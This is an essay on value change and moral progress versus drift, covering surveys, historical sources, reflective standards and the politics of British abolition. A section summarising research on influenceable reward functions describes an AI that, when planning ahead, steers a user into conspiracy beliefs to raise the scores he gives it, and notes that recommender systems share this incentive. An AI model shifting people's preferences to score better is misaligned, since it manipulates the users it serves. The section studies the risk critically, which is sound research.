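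People may also underestimate how much they will change in future. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They compared how much people expected their personalities, values and preferences to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older said theirs had changed over the last ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger expected. *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change* (Luke and Westberg, 2022) applies this "end-of-history illusion" to political attitudes and argues that it is linked to polarisation.

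Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over ten years but expected no further change. This roughly matches how those traits usually develop, so the participants may have known what to expect. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* considers whether people, at least in Britain, want to believe they have improved so much that little room for improvement is left. People may also exaggerate their past changes, which would produce the same gap even if their predictions were accurate. The best way to rule this out is to follow the same people over time. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compares people's beliefs with such data and finds that they do underestimate change.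 But this result is about personality, and values might behave differently.

*Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* found that people with extreme opinions tended to become more moderate over several years, although participants in one of its experiments expected extreme opinions to be the most stable. Some of this moderation may be an effect of the scale, since someone who starts at one end can move in only one direction.

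### What repeated surveys can see

A survey organisation can track changes in values without relying on anyone's memory by repeatedly asking new people the same questions. The General Social Survey has done this in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981.

Surveys can detect changes too slow for people to notice on their own. Suppose the share of people who accept some practice falls by a tenth of a percentage point a year, or 10 points a century. Two surveys of 1,000 people each would have to be about 44 years apart before the expected change stood out from sampling error. With annual surveys of the same size, the trend would stand out after 23 rounds.

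These surveys can still be useful despite choice blindness, because averages can be steadier than individual answers. It is unclear what one person's answer measures if that person will soon defend the opposite, and *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) reports that surveys generally fail to identify firm, deeply held beliefs, even among people who say they are completely certain. But if a fifth of people always answer at random, a real fall in support from 60% to 40% will look like a fall from 58% to 42%. Random answers make the trend look smaller but don't reverse it.

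Changes in what words mean are harder to deal with. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that people in Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, though there was far more of it in 2022. If people adjust their idea of "honest" in the same way, they could give the same answers to a question about honesty for a century while behaviour changed a great deal. Asking about specific acts, such as muggings, avoids much of this problem. To track standards rather than behaviour, researchers could ask people to judge the same detailed cases every decade. If 80% of people would allow a particular medical experiment in 2030 and only 50% would allow the same experiment in 2060, their standards have changed.

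People may come to judge the same case differently because the world has changed, even if their values haven't. An experiment that uses patients' records may seem harmless until software can identify any patient from a few details. Researchers can ask people why they gave their answer, which would show whether their values or their view of the facts had changed.

Surveys also miss whatever nobody thinks to ask about. Few pollsters in 1950 would have asked about factory farming, so answers to a question added today have no earlier answers to be compared with. Alexander found no questions about sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism or religion among the roughly hundred that Mastroianni and Gilbert used to measure current morality. Someone could track the answers to those questions for 50 years and still miss some of the largest changes in what people think is right.

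### Older texts and models of the past

For anything before the 1930s, researchers depend mainly on what people wrote down. Laws, sermons, letters, newspapers and court records go back centuries, and computers can now search them in bulk. Researchers can use these records to find when an argument first appeared, or when writers stopped treating a practice as normal. But the records mostly preserve the views of people who could write and whose papers somebody kept, so an archive from a slave society will contain far more from owners than from slaves.

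Counting words is particularly risky because their meanings can change. Levari and colleagues note that Webster's dictionary defined "aggression" in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", whereas some people now use it for failing to make enough eye contact. If the word became twice as common, the cause might be more violence, more concern about violence or a broader definition. To tell these apart, researchers have to read the passages or have software classify what each one describes.

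Language models trained only on text from before a certain date could in principle answer questions that no pollster asked at the time. Researchers might train one model on writing from before 1850 and another on writing from before 1900, then give both the same 200 moral cases. This resembles the stored founders' mind that Finnveden and colleagues propose, but it would be used to measure change rather than prevent it. However, such models would inherit all the gaps in the archives and have much less text to learn from. Later views could enter through modern editions, wrongly dated documents, or any training by present-day people to make the model answer helpfully. A model's answer would also be a guess about what writers of the time would have said, not a count of what people thought.

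Researchers could test this method on periods for which they have both texts and surveys. They could train a series of models on text up to 1975, 1985, 1995 and so on, and see whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as real survey answers. If they didn't, there would be little reason to trust the method for 1850.

### Whether institutions would notice in time

Institutions can therefore use surveys to detect some changes that individuals miss, at least over decades and in countries where people can answer pollsters honestly. This supports hopes for a long reflection or a viatopia, because it suggests that societies can notice changes in their values, as corrective control requires. It also supports Hanson's view that people should learn to track cultural change before they try to steer it. But a ruler who wanted to make values permanent could use the same surveys to find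 where dissent was starting. And if AI changed values within a few years, a survey held every five years might record the change only after it was complete.

Collecting good data doesn't guarantee that people will believe it. In pilot studies, Mastroianni and Dana showed participants the real polling figures, but this didn't correct their beliefs, mainly because they thought the figures were false. Online volunteers have some reason to expect tricks from psychologists, and citizens might trust a national statistics office more. If they don't, officials could know that values were drifting while the public demanded action against a different change that wasn't happening.

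A long-running study could test this. Every five years, researchers would put perhaps 200 cases, including some about sex, family, religion and loyalty, to new representative samples in many countries, using the same wording each time. They would announce in advance how large a change they would count as real. Otherwise they could easily raise false alarms, since at the usual 5% standard of significance about ten of the 200 cases would appear to have changed by chance alone. If they had to reword a case, they would give half the sample the old version and half the new one for at least one round, to measure the effect of the rewording.

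In each round, another group would guess how answers had changed since the study began, and a further group would see the real results before saying which changes worried them. If the guesses were usually right about direction and size, societies would need these instruments less than the experiments suggest. If the guesses were poor but people who saw the results accepted them and changed their priorities, institutions could make up for what individuals miss. If people saw accurate results and kept worrying about the same things, there would be much less hope for corrective control.

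## How to tell moral progress from moral drift

Even a perfect survey would only show that values had changed. People would still have to decide whether to welcome the change, and any standard they used would be a product of earlier changes.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how the values people grew up with affect their view of history. Many people believe that attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved over the past few hundred years. But these changes produced the values they grew up with, so they unsurprisingly prefer them. The paper suggests that if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. People who held those values would probably call that progress too.

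People can also easily overlook ways the world has got worse by their own standards. Total utilitarians, for example, might regret that families have shrunk. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the US would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive, if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

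Two examples will help compare standards. In one, a society that expected wives to obey their husbands comes to reject this. In the other, people in 2200 come to think of privacy as selfish and let everyone see their messages, bank accounts and medical records. Most people today would call the first change progress and the second a loss.

### Present values and moral truth

The simplest standard for judging a moral change is whatever people value now. Nobody can act on values they don't hold, and strong moral feelings are a useful check on clever arguments. If someone's theory of society implies they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, they should trust their revulsion over the theory.

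Judged by present values, the end of wives' duty to obey their husbands was good and the end of privacy would be bad. But a husband in 1700 could have condemned the first change by the values of his time, and people in 2200 could approve of the second by theirs. Each generation would conclude that values had improved up to its own time and that any later departure was a mistake. People also can't use their present values to discover that those values are wrong as a whole, though anyone who looks at the past has reason to suspect that some of them are.

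Another possible standard is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. *The despair of normative realism bot* uses "non-naturalism" for the view that this truth consists of facts beyond the natural world. Such a truth would explain how a whole society can be mistaken. If wives never owed their husbands obedience, they didn't owe it even when every husband and wife believed they did.

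Moral truth is hard to discover. Engineers who misjudge a bridge's strength may see it fall down, but a society that misjudges the value of privacy may never get such a clear sign. Anyone who believes in moral truth has to admit that people in 2200 might have discovered that privacy never mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the truth might strike most people as weird or even alien. People might then learn it without caring, or avoid learning it in case it made them care.

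People who doubt that there is a moral truth can still believe that their values might be mistaken. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that they can interpret "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

### What people would endorse after reflection

On this third standard, people should value what they would value if they knew the facts and had thought everything through. This is appealing because people can make mistakes by their own standards, and Carlsmith (2021) gives several examples in *On the limits of idealized values*. A man wants his new puppy to be happy, but would stop caring in this way if he knew it was a robot with no feelings. A woman is passionate about a cause, but would lose interest if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend.

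Belief in women's obedience often rested on false claims about their abilities, so many who held it might have given it up on learning the facts, though those who valued obedience for its own sake might not have. Privacy is harder to judge. If people today want it mainly because they fear employers and the police, and those dangers have disappeared by 2200, they might agree on reflection that nobody needs it any more. But they might disagree if they want some part of life that nobody else can see.

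Carlsmith objects that nobody has said clearly what makes reflection ideal. Supposing that it requires knowing everything relevant, he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This being admits that it can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith doesn't see how his present self could tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

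A more ordinary version of this problem involves a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. If her true values are the ones she would hold after ideal reflection, then whether they are selfish or generous depends on whether that reflection includes reading the novel. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but she might say the same after being brainwashed.

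A person deciding how to reflect on her values could choose a method according to her current preferences. But these may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that the method was bad. She could instead use the method she would choose if she were wiser, but then she would need to know what counts as wiser. She could also have other versions of herself check each step, and further versions check the checkers, but this has no natural end. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers. Their advice may deserve great weight, but people still have to decide whether to take it, and in doing so they partly create their own values.

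A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* takes a similar view, that one's true values are whatever comes out of a process of reflection one endorses. Another commenter replied with a story about a man trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number. He uses the best method he knows but gets the wrong answer because he lacks crucial information. Then a hypnotist persuades him that the answer is 2 × 2. People's chosen methods of reflection could fail in the same ways. The first commenter pointed out that a number has a correct factorisation whatever method anyone uses, whereas there may be no correct values apart from those the process produces. This is a fair reply, but it gives people even more reason to care which process they use.

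### Why the order of learning matters

Two people could use the same method and learn the same things, but still end up with different values because they learned those things in a different order. The commenter with the story about factors asks whether someone who set out to learn everything relevant to ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever they read first will affect how they interpret what they read later. Even someone with perfect memory and enormous intelligence might not consider every idea fairly, and it isn't clear what considering them fairly would mean.

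A toy model shows how this can happen. Moral views lie on a line, and two people, Ann and Ben, start at 0. Both will hear four arguments, whose conclusions lie at 1, 2, −1 and −2. They adopt an argument's conclusion only if it is within 1.5 of their current view. If Ann hears the arguments in the order 1, 2, −1, −2, she moves to 1, then to 2, and rejects the other two. If Ben hears them in the order −1, −2, 1, 2, he ends at −2. After that, they will stay on opposite sides of 0, however many times they hear the four arguments again and in whatever order.

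Being more open-minded doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If Ann and Ben adopted every conclusion they heard, each would end up with the last one. If they remembered all four and took the average, both would end at 0, so reflection need not depend on order. But someone has to decide that averaging is the right way to weigh arguments, and it would be a poor way if three of the four were nonsense.

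With powerful AI, people could run their reflection many times in different orders and see which conclusions kept coming up. A conclusion that appeared in 99 runs out of 100 would deserve more trust than one that appeared in 40. If the conclusions differed between runs, people would at least learn which of their values depended on the order, but they would still have to choose between the results.

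### Whether reflective people would agree

Path dependence would matter less if nearly everyone ended up with roughly the same values, and there are reasons to hope for this. Many moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could help settle such disputes and point out errors of reasoning. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Ord, commenting on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, adds that past moral progress happened even though few people were free to think about moral questions and many of them were cut off from one another.

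MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that agreement would be broad. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. For instance, one person may think a good life consists of pleasure, and another that it consists of getting what one wants. They can work together to cure diseases. But if they had the technology to redesign lives completely, the first might aim for endless undifferentiated bliss, which the second might think barely worth having.

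Some present agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People may also agree because they have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have all set off from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

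Past moral progress may have depended on conditions that won't last. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Even if reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, people might not act on them. For example, someone who suspects that they would decide against buying their partner a birthday present after years of ethical reflection will probably still buy one.

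MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect people to agree in detail if there is no moral truth. Even two people who both believed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but taken to extremes, the first view leads to a universe full of bliss and the second to an empty one. He describes convergence among most humans as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

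These are good reasons not to expect agreement on the best possible future, but correction requires much less agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. People who disagree about the best future may still agree that slavery should not return. Carlsmith allows that his possible wiser selves might differ a good deal even if almost none of them wanted to torture cats. Reflection may therefore be better at ruling out terrible changes than at choosing between tolerable ones, and the end of privacy could turn out to be terrible or tolerable.

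### AI that changes the people it serves

AI makes this problem practical, because a system that serves someone for years can also change what that person wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as something the AI's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which scores the AI's actions as a person in that state would. In many cases no plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, so the AI can't simply do what the person wants.

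For example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have a similar incentive.

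They compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement an AI should try to satisfy, and found a serious flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The AI gains by winning the person over by any means, since earlier objections don't count |
| The person at the start | The AI may hold people to values they would have outgrown |
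| The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their values unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI is less capable |
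| One version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody has to pick the version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become | One version's objection can rule out almost anything |

For an AI, judging by what a person wants at the start is equivalent to judging by present values, and it can go wrong. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. Ideal reflection is another rule that treats one version of the person as correct, so people still face the difficulty of choosing which version.

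Carroll and colleagues proposed the rule in the last row themselves. It allows a plan π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score as judged in state of mind θ. If several plans pass, the AI must choose one that no other passing plan improves on for some versions of the person without making it worse for others. This protects Bob, but it is very cautious. The researchers think the model could extend to whole societies. If a society that believed in obedience counted as one of the versions, its objection would have been enough to prevent the end of obedience.

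The same scores could also describe a case most people would approve of. Suppose Bob is a child who hates reading, and the AI gets him to read until he loves it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may not be in the mathematics at all. How the AI changed Bob seems to matter, for instance whether it lied to him and whether he could have stopped it. People in the model score the AI's actions but can't directly score how their own minds change, and the researchers suggest adding this. The result is therefore more damaging to standards based only on how satisfied people are than to standards based on how their values changed.

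Their simple examples prove only that each rule can fail. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Whether the change came about fairly

The fourth standard is about process: a change in values is acceptable if the people who changed their minds were not deceived or coerced and kept the power to object. Its main advantage is that people can apply it without already knowing which values are best. In the discussion of Dai's proposal, one participant thought that values could develop in several legitimate ways. In this participant's view, good reflection should steer people away from slavery and cults, but it might not matter exactly how libertarian they became.

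Women who rejected the norm that wives should obey their husbands argued against it in public and organised, often against people with much more power. The norm had relied partly on coercion, since the law in many countries made it hard for wives to own property or leave their husbands. Wives' apparent agreement was therefore weak evidence that they accepted the norm.

If people came to value privacy less, they would have to find out why before they could tell whether the change was progress or drift. Companies that profited from personal data might have hidden what they did with it, or employers might have refused to hire anyone who kept secrets. Whether people could reverse the change would also matter. Those who can't hold a private conversation will find it hard to organise against the new norm, so even someone with no view about the value of privacy has a reason to slow the change.

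But an unfair process can produce good values. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, British pressure led many countries to abolish slavery and the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Few people would want to undo these changes because of how they began. Also, people could argue freely and honestly and still come to believe something terrible.

It is also hard to say which influences are unfair when they involve neither lies nor force. Carlsmith considers treating persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was, as hypnosis might. But by that test, children's love of their home town would be suspect, because they come to love it wherever they grow up, and few people object to that. The test could also miss harmful ideas that take hold because of their content. An unfair process is a reason to examine a change closely and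 to restore people's ability to reject it, but it doesn't prove that the new values are worse.

### What present people may decide for their successors

The standards so far apply to people who already exist, but present people also influence which people and AI systems will exist later and what they will care about. Hanson accuses those who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as an enemy because it is different. He expects AI to resemble humans fairly closely, because people will design it to fill human roles and laws will constrain it. He also expects future humans to differ greatly from people today, mostly through competition and accident rather than careful thought. If people would let their human descendants go their own way, he sees little reason to treat AI differently.

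Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from human roles to human values, and doubts that laws would protect people if AI held most of the hard power. He takes the comparison with future humans more seriously but, unlike Hanson, concludes that if later humans would create a world that present people would find worthless even after careful reflection, then present people who care about the future have a reason to steer it more.

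One common argument against steering is that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If people accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad nobody had prevented this. Successors' approval therefore can't show that leaving them alone was right. It can't show that controlling them was right either, since a tyrant could design grateful subjects.

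Still, Carlsmith feels uneasy about controlling future values, and another of his essays gives a good reason for this. Some people fear AI because they believe a powerful agent with even slightly wrong values would ruin the future. But humans also differ in their values, and each person's values change. Someone who took this fear to its limit would trust nobody else with power, and couldn't trust even their own later self, whose values might have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, but uses it to show where the demand for exactly the right values can lead.

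Artificial successors raise a further problem because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn, people could design digital minds that never complain and really enjoy servitude. A wife raised to obey could still come to resent it, but these minds might be unable to. Nobody would have deceived or coerced them, since they didn't exist before someone gave them their values. A fair process must therefore also require that new minds can examine and reject the values they start with.

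Present people can't avoid influencing their successors, so it makes little sense to say they have no right to. Their claim to influence them is strongest when they are preventing something nearly any reflective person would condemn, or protecting their successors' ability to think and object. It is much weaker when they want successors to share their view of privacy, because that view may be wrong and their successors will have to live with the result.

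### Correcting values while the standard is in dispute

People can start correcting changes in values before they agree on a standard for judging them. The return of slavery would violate present values and the requirement of a fair process, and it is hard to imagine many people endorsing it on reflection, so people can resist it firmly. When the standards conflict, as they may over privacy, people can try to keep the change reversible while they learn more.

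Suppose a change will bring a gain of 1 a year if it is good and a loss of 1 a year if it is bad, in either case for 200 years, and people need 20 years to find out which it is. If the odds are even, making the change permanent now has an expected result of 0. Studying it for 20 years and then adopting it only if it is good has an expected result of 0.5 × 180 = 90. Adopting it now and reversing it after 20 years if it is bad has an expected result of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 20 = 90. With a 70% chance that the change is good, the reversible trial is better than waiting, by 134 to 126. With a 30% chance, waiting is better, by 54 to 46. In all three cases, both options are much better than making the change permanent before knowing whether it is good.

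After 20 years, people may no longer be able to judge whether a change was good. Children who grew up without privacy, for example, might not understand why anyone had wanted it. To guard against this, a society could write down in advance what would count as failure, such as employers punishing people for their private opinions, and let some towns keep the old privacy norms. People in both kinds of town would be biased, but each group could point out drawbacks that the other had stopped noticing.

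People can also repair an unfair process without deciding whether the new values are better. Suppose people came to value privacy less while companies hid how they used personal data. A government could make the companies publish the facts, protect those who still wanted privacy, and then let people debate the issue again. If supporters of the change denied that anyone had been misled, a court could examine the companies' records. Whether people were misled is much easier to settle than how much privacy is worth.

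## Whether argument and deliberation change values

Even a fair debate can correct a society's values only if arguments change what people care about. Ord's long reflection and MacAskill's viatopia both depend on this happening among millions of people. The change also has to last, since a conviction that fades within a year can't guide a civilization. Writers on this subject often cite the abolition of slavery, because campaigners argued against an ancient and profitable institution and won.

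### Why Britain turned against slavery

British campaigners began to organise against the Atlantic slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833, about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions for abolition, and Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

The arguments against slavery were much older than the campaign to abolish it. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that a long Latin legal tradition treated slavery as contrary to natural law. In the 16th century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But nobody before the 18th century had built a movement to end slavery everywhere. Many Britons sensed that the slave trade was wrong but regarded it as part of how the world worked.

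Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) connects the move from unease about slavery to action against it with changing British views of empire and nation. In Brown's account, the politics of the American Revolution made it hard to keep treating slavery as nobody's responsibility, and the loss of the colonies led powerful Britons to ask what was wrong with their empire. Opposing slavery became a sign of virtue, and most petitioners had to give up nothing to do it because the plantations were overseas. As Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, it also served evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their denominational identity. Brown thinks the most important individual was Thomas Clarkson, who devoted himself to a national campaign until 1807.

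MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future*, but Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses how much depended on the choices of activists. MacAskill particularly admires Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and then used guerrilla theatre to shame slave owners. The difference in emphasis matters to anyone who hopes to change a society's values by argument, because campaigners can choose to be as stubborn as Lay but can't bring about events like Britain's loss of the thirteen colonies.

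Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were declining and its new industrial economy no longer needed them. Most specialists now reject the claim about decline, since plantations were still making good money. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it was no longer profitable.

Abolition was also expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the compensation to slave owners at £20 million, about 5% of GDP. It also describes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the Royal Navy's patrols against slave ships, which occupied over 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850 and brought Britain no direct economic benefit. When critics tried to end the patrols, ideology was the main influence on how MPs voted. This is good evidence that moral conviction can sustain a costly policy for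 decades. However, the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. The big fall came after Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1850. Argument may have persuaded the British, but Brazil passed its law partly because the navy had been seizing Brazilian ships.

Economic interest still helped determine who listened to the case against slavery. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, compared about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833 with the growth of industry in 9,134 parishes. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they used coal deposits and 15th-century water mills to predict where it would grow. Parishes that industrialised sent more petitions against slavery, and MPs with manufacturing interests were more likely to take the abolitionists' side in 1833. These MPs had little to lose, since only one of them had links to plantations,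 compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. But self-interest can't explain everything, because only 7% of titled MPs had such links, yet titled MPs were, if anything, less supportive of abolition than others. Manufacturers also spoke more about harm and fairness than other MPs did, even when the subject wasn't slavery.

Some of the change in Britain's values therefore seems to have come from selection. Industry gave more power to people who already held different values, so the views of the powerful could shift without anyone changing their mind.

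Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that MacAskill credits moral entrepreneurs with ending slavery and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. This is a little unfair, since MacAskill lists enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery, though he gives them much less attention. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas in a revolution that began in 1791. About 4,000 people rose up in Barbados in 1816 (Høgsbjerg, *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823*), and another major revolt followed in Demerara. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) finds that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. Leon-Ablan's explanation is that revolts made slaves a worse investment, so owners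 became more willing to give them up for compensation. If so, those owners may have come to accept abolition without any change in their values.

These accounts mostly explain different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Argument and organisation best explain why a movement existed and why the patrols continued. Interests and revolts help explain why Parliament finally voted as it did. Abolition supports the hope that reasons can change values, but in this case a permanent lobby promoted the reasons, and the audience could agree without serious harm to its own interests.

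### Whether it could have gone the other way

Brown thinks an antislavery movement was very unlikely to arise, though he admits that nobody can prove it. He thinks success was far more likely once the movement existed, because each generation would fight over slavery again. The campaigners still needed luck. The ministry of 1806 and the electoral reform of 1832 brought their allies to power for reasons that had almost nothing to do with slavery.

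People who call abolition contingent may mean that its timing was a matter of luck, or that it might never have happened. Suppose each generation had a 5% chance of starting a serious movement. The chance that no movement had started would be about 60% after ten generations and 13% after 40, or about a thousand years. Legal slavery could then easily have lasted until today, although organised opposition would probably have appeared within those thousand years.

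To show that abolition was close to inevitable, historians would need to find movements that arose independently in several countries, but they have little such evidence. The founder of France's abolitionist society took his inspiration from a visit to London, so France isn't a separate case. Wiblin suggested to Brown that historians could look instead at other reforms with similar principles. If those also arose independently, they and abolition might have a common source, such as growing wealth or education. But these movements weren't independent either. Brown traces the 19th-century campaign for women's rights directly to the one against slavery.

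A more promising test would compare places with similar wealth, industry and press freedom but different amounts of campaigning. If slavery ended at about the same time in places with no campaigners and no foreign pressure, Brown would probably be wrong. If rich, literate societies kept it until somebody made them stop, his view would look much stronger. He already has some evidence of this kind, since the wealthiest European countries of the 18th century were deeply committed to slavery.

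### Safety and protest

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral concern widens when people feel safe. They think evolution gave humans a flexible moral psychology. People tend to limit their concern to their own group where disease, violence or scarcity makes strangers dangerous, but can extend it to outsiders where life is secure and institutions help strangers cooperate. Because this response depends on how threatened people feel, a demagogue who compares a minority to vermin can narrow people's concern even in a rich and peaceful country.

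Brown firmly rejected a similar suggestion from Wiblin, that growing wealth and education would have turned people against slavery anyway. He pointed out that Rome was rich and was probably the largest slaveholding society up to that time. Buchanan and Powell can reply that safety makes wider concern possible without guaranteeing it. That is reasonable, but then safety alone doesn't explain why some safe people argue for outsiders while others buy them as slaves.

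Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has written about British abolition, argues that power distorts moral thinking. People who benefit from an arrangement find it easy to defend and seldom have to answer those it harms, so more careful reasoning among the powerful may only produce better excuses. The excluded can correct this bias through contention, including petitions, lawsuits, strikes and revolts, which forces others to deal with them as people who make claims. For example, *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* describes how new laws to soften slavery after 1807 encouraged enslaved people to take complaints of abuse to colonial magistrates, which strengthened their claim to be subjects of the Crown and not merely property.

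Leon-Ablan's results only partly fit Anderson's theory. Revolts changed votes, as Anderson would expect, but if they did so by lowering the price of slaves, they may not have corrected anyone's bias. Researchers could test which explanation is right by applying Figueroa and Fouka's analysis of speeches to MPs from the constituencies most exposed to revolts. Anderson's explanation would gain support if those MPs began to describe enslaved people as having rights, while the economic explanation would gain support if they talked only about costs and compensation.

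Buchanan and Powell would see war and scarcity as the main dangers to a long reflection. Anderson's theory implies that even a calm, orderly one could fail if its organisers kept the peace by excluding protesters.

### Which arguments win over time

Pontus Strimling, who worked with Vartanova on how well people judge changes in opinion, has a theory about which moral positions gain support. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, whereas arguments about authority, loyalty and purity work mainly on conservatives. A position with better harm and fairness arguments can therefore win over both liberals and conservatives. In 2019 Strimling and colleagues tested this theory against 44 years of polling on 74 issues. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that positions with a stronger connection to harm and fairness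 were more likely to gain support and gained it faster. Support for gay rights grew quickly because opponents relied on arguments about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

A simple calculation shows how a small advantage adds up. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a position, *a* the chance that an opponent converts in a given year, and *b* the chance that a supporter leaves. Then

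p(next) = p + a(1 − p) − bp

and support moves towards a/(a + b). If support starts at 40%, with *a* at 4% and *b* at 1%, it reaches 66% after 20 years. If both chances are 2.5%, it reaches only 46%.

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested how 375 people responded to moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while other kinds mostly moved conservatives. Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that this difference tilts public debate towards liberal values over time.

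Evidence from everyday discussion is weaker. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) analysed two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents in total. The more often liberals discussed politics, the more liberal their views were, but among conservatives the amount of discussion made little difference. Conservatives may hear arguments that pull them in both directions. Alternatively, discussion may not have changed anyone's views, and liberals with firm views may just like talking about them.

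Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments aren't enough to change values unless people are also discussing the question. A government could therefore stop the change by shutting down the discussion.

If the theory is right, reasons do change values on a large scale, but nobody directs the overall change. Each person may have a good reason for changing their mind about a particular issue, yet nobody decided that harm and fairness should gradually outweigh loyalty and purity across society. In the toy model from the first section, this tilt toward harm and fairness would be a steady push.

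### Adults who seldom change

Other research suggests that adults rarely change their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, two years apart. Suppose someone answers 4 the first time and 6 the second. If they have changed their mind, their third answer should be close to 6. If their answers vary randomly around a settled view of about 5, the third should be close to 5. Overall, the answers fitted settled views somewhat better. A later analysis of more than 500 questions, using a different method, found stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people formed before adulthood.

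These results are compatible with Strimling's because Kiley and Vaisey followed individuals for four years, while Strimling's team followed whole populations for decades. If 1% of the remaining opponents convert permanently each year, only about 4% convert during a four-year panel, which is easy to miss among so many wavering answers, but 26% convert over 30 years.

Public opinion can also change without any adult changing their mind. If adult life lasts about 60 years, new adults replace roughly 1.7% of the adult population each year. If 70% of the new adults accept some practice but only 30% of those who die did, acceptance rises by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, or 20 points in 30 years. Arguments might still cause this change, because children form their values partly from the arguments they hear.

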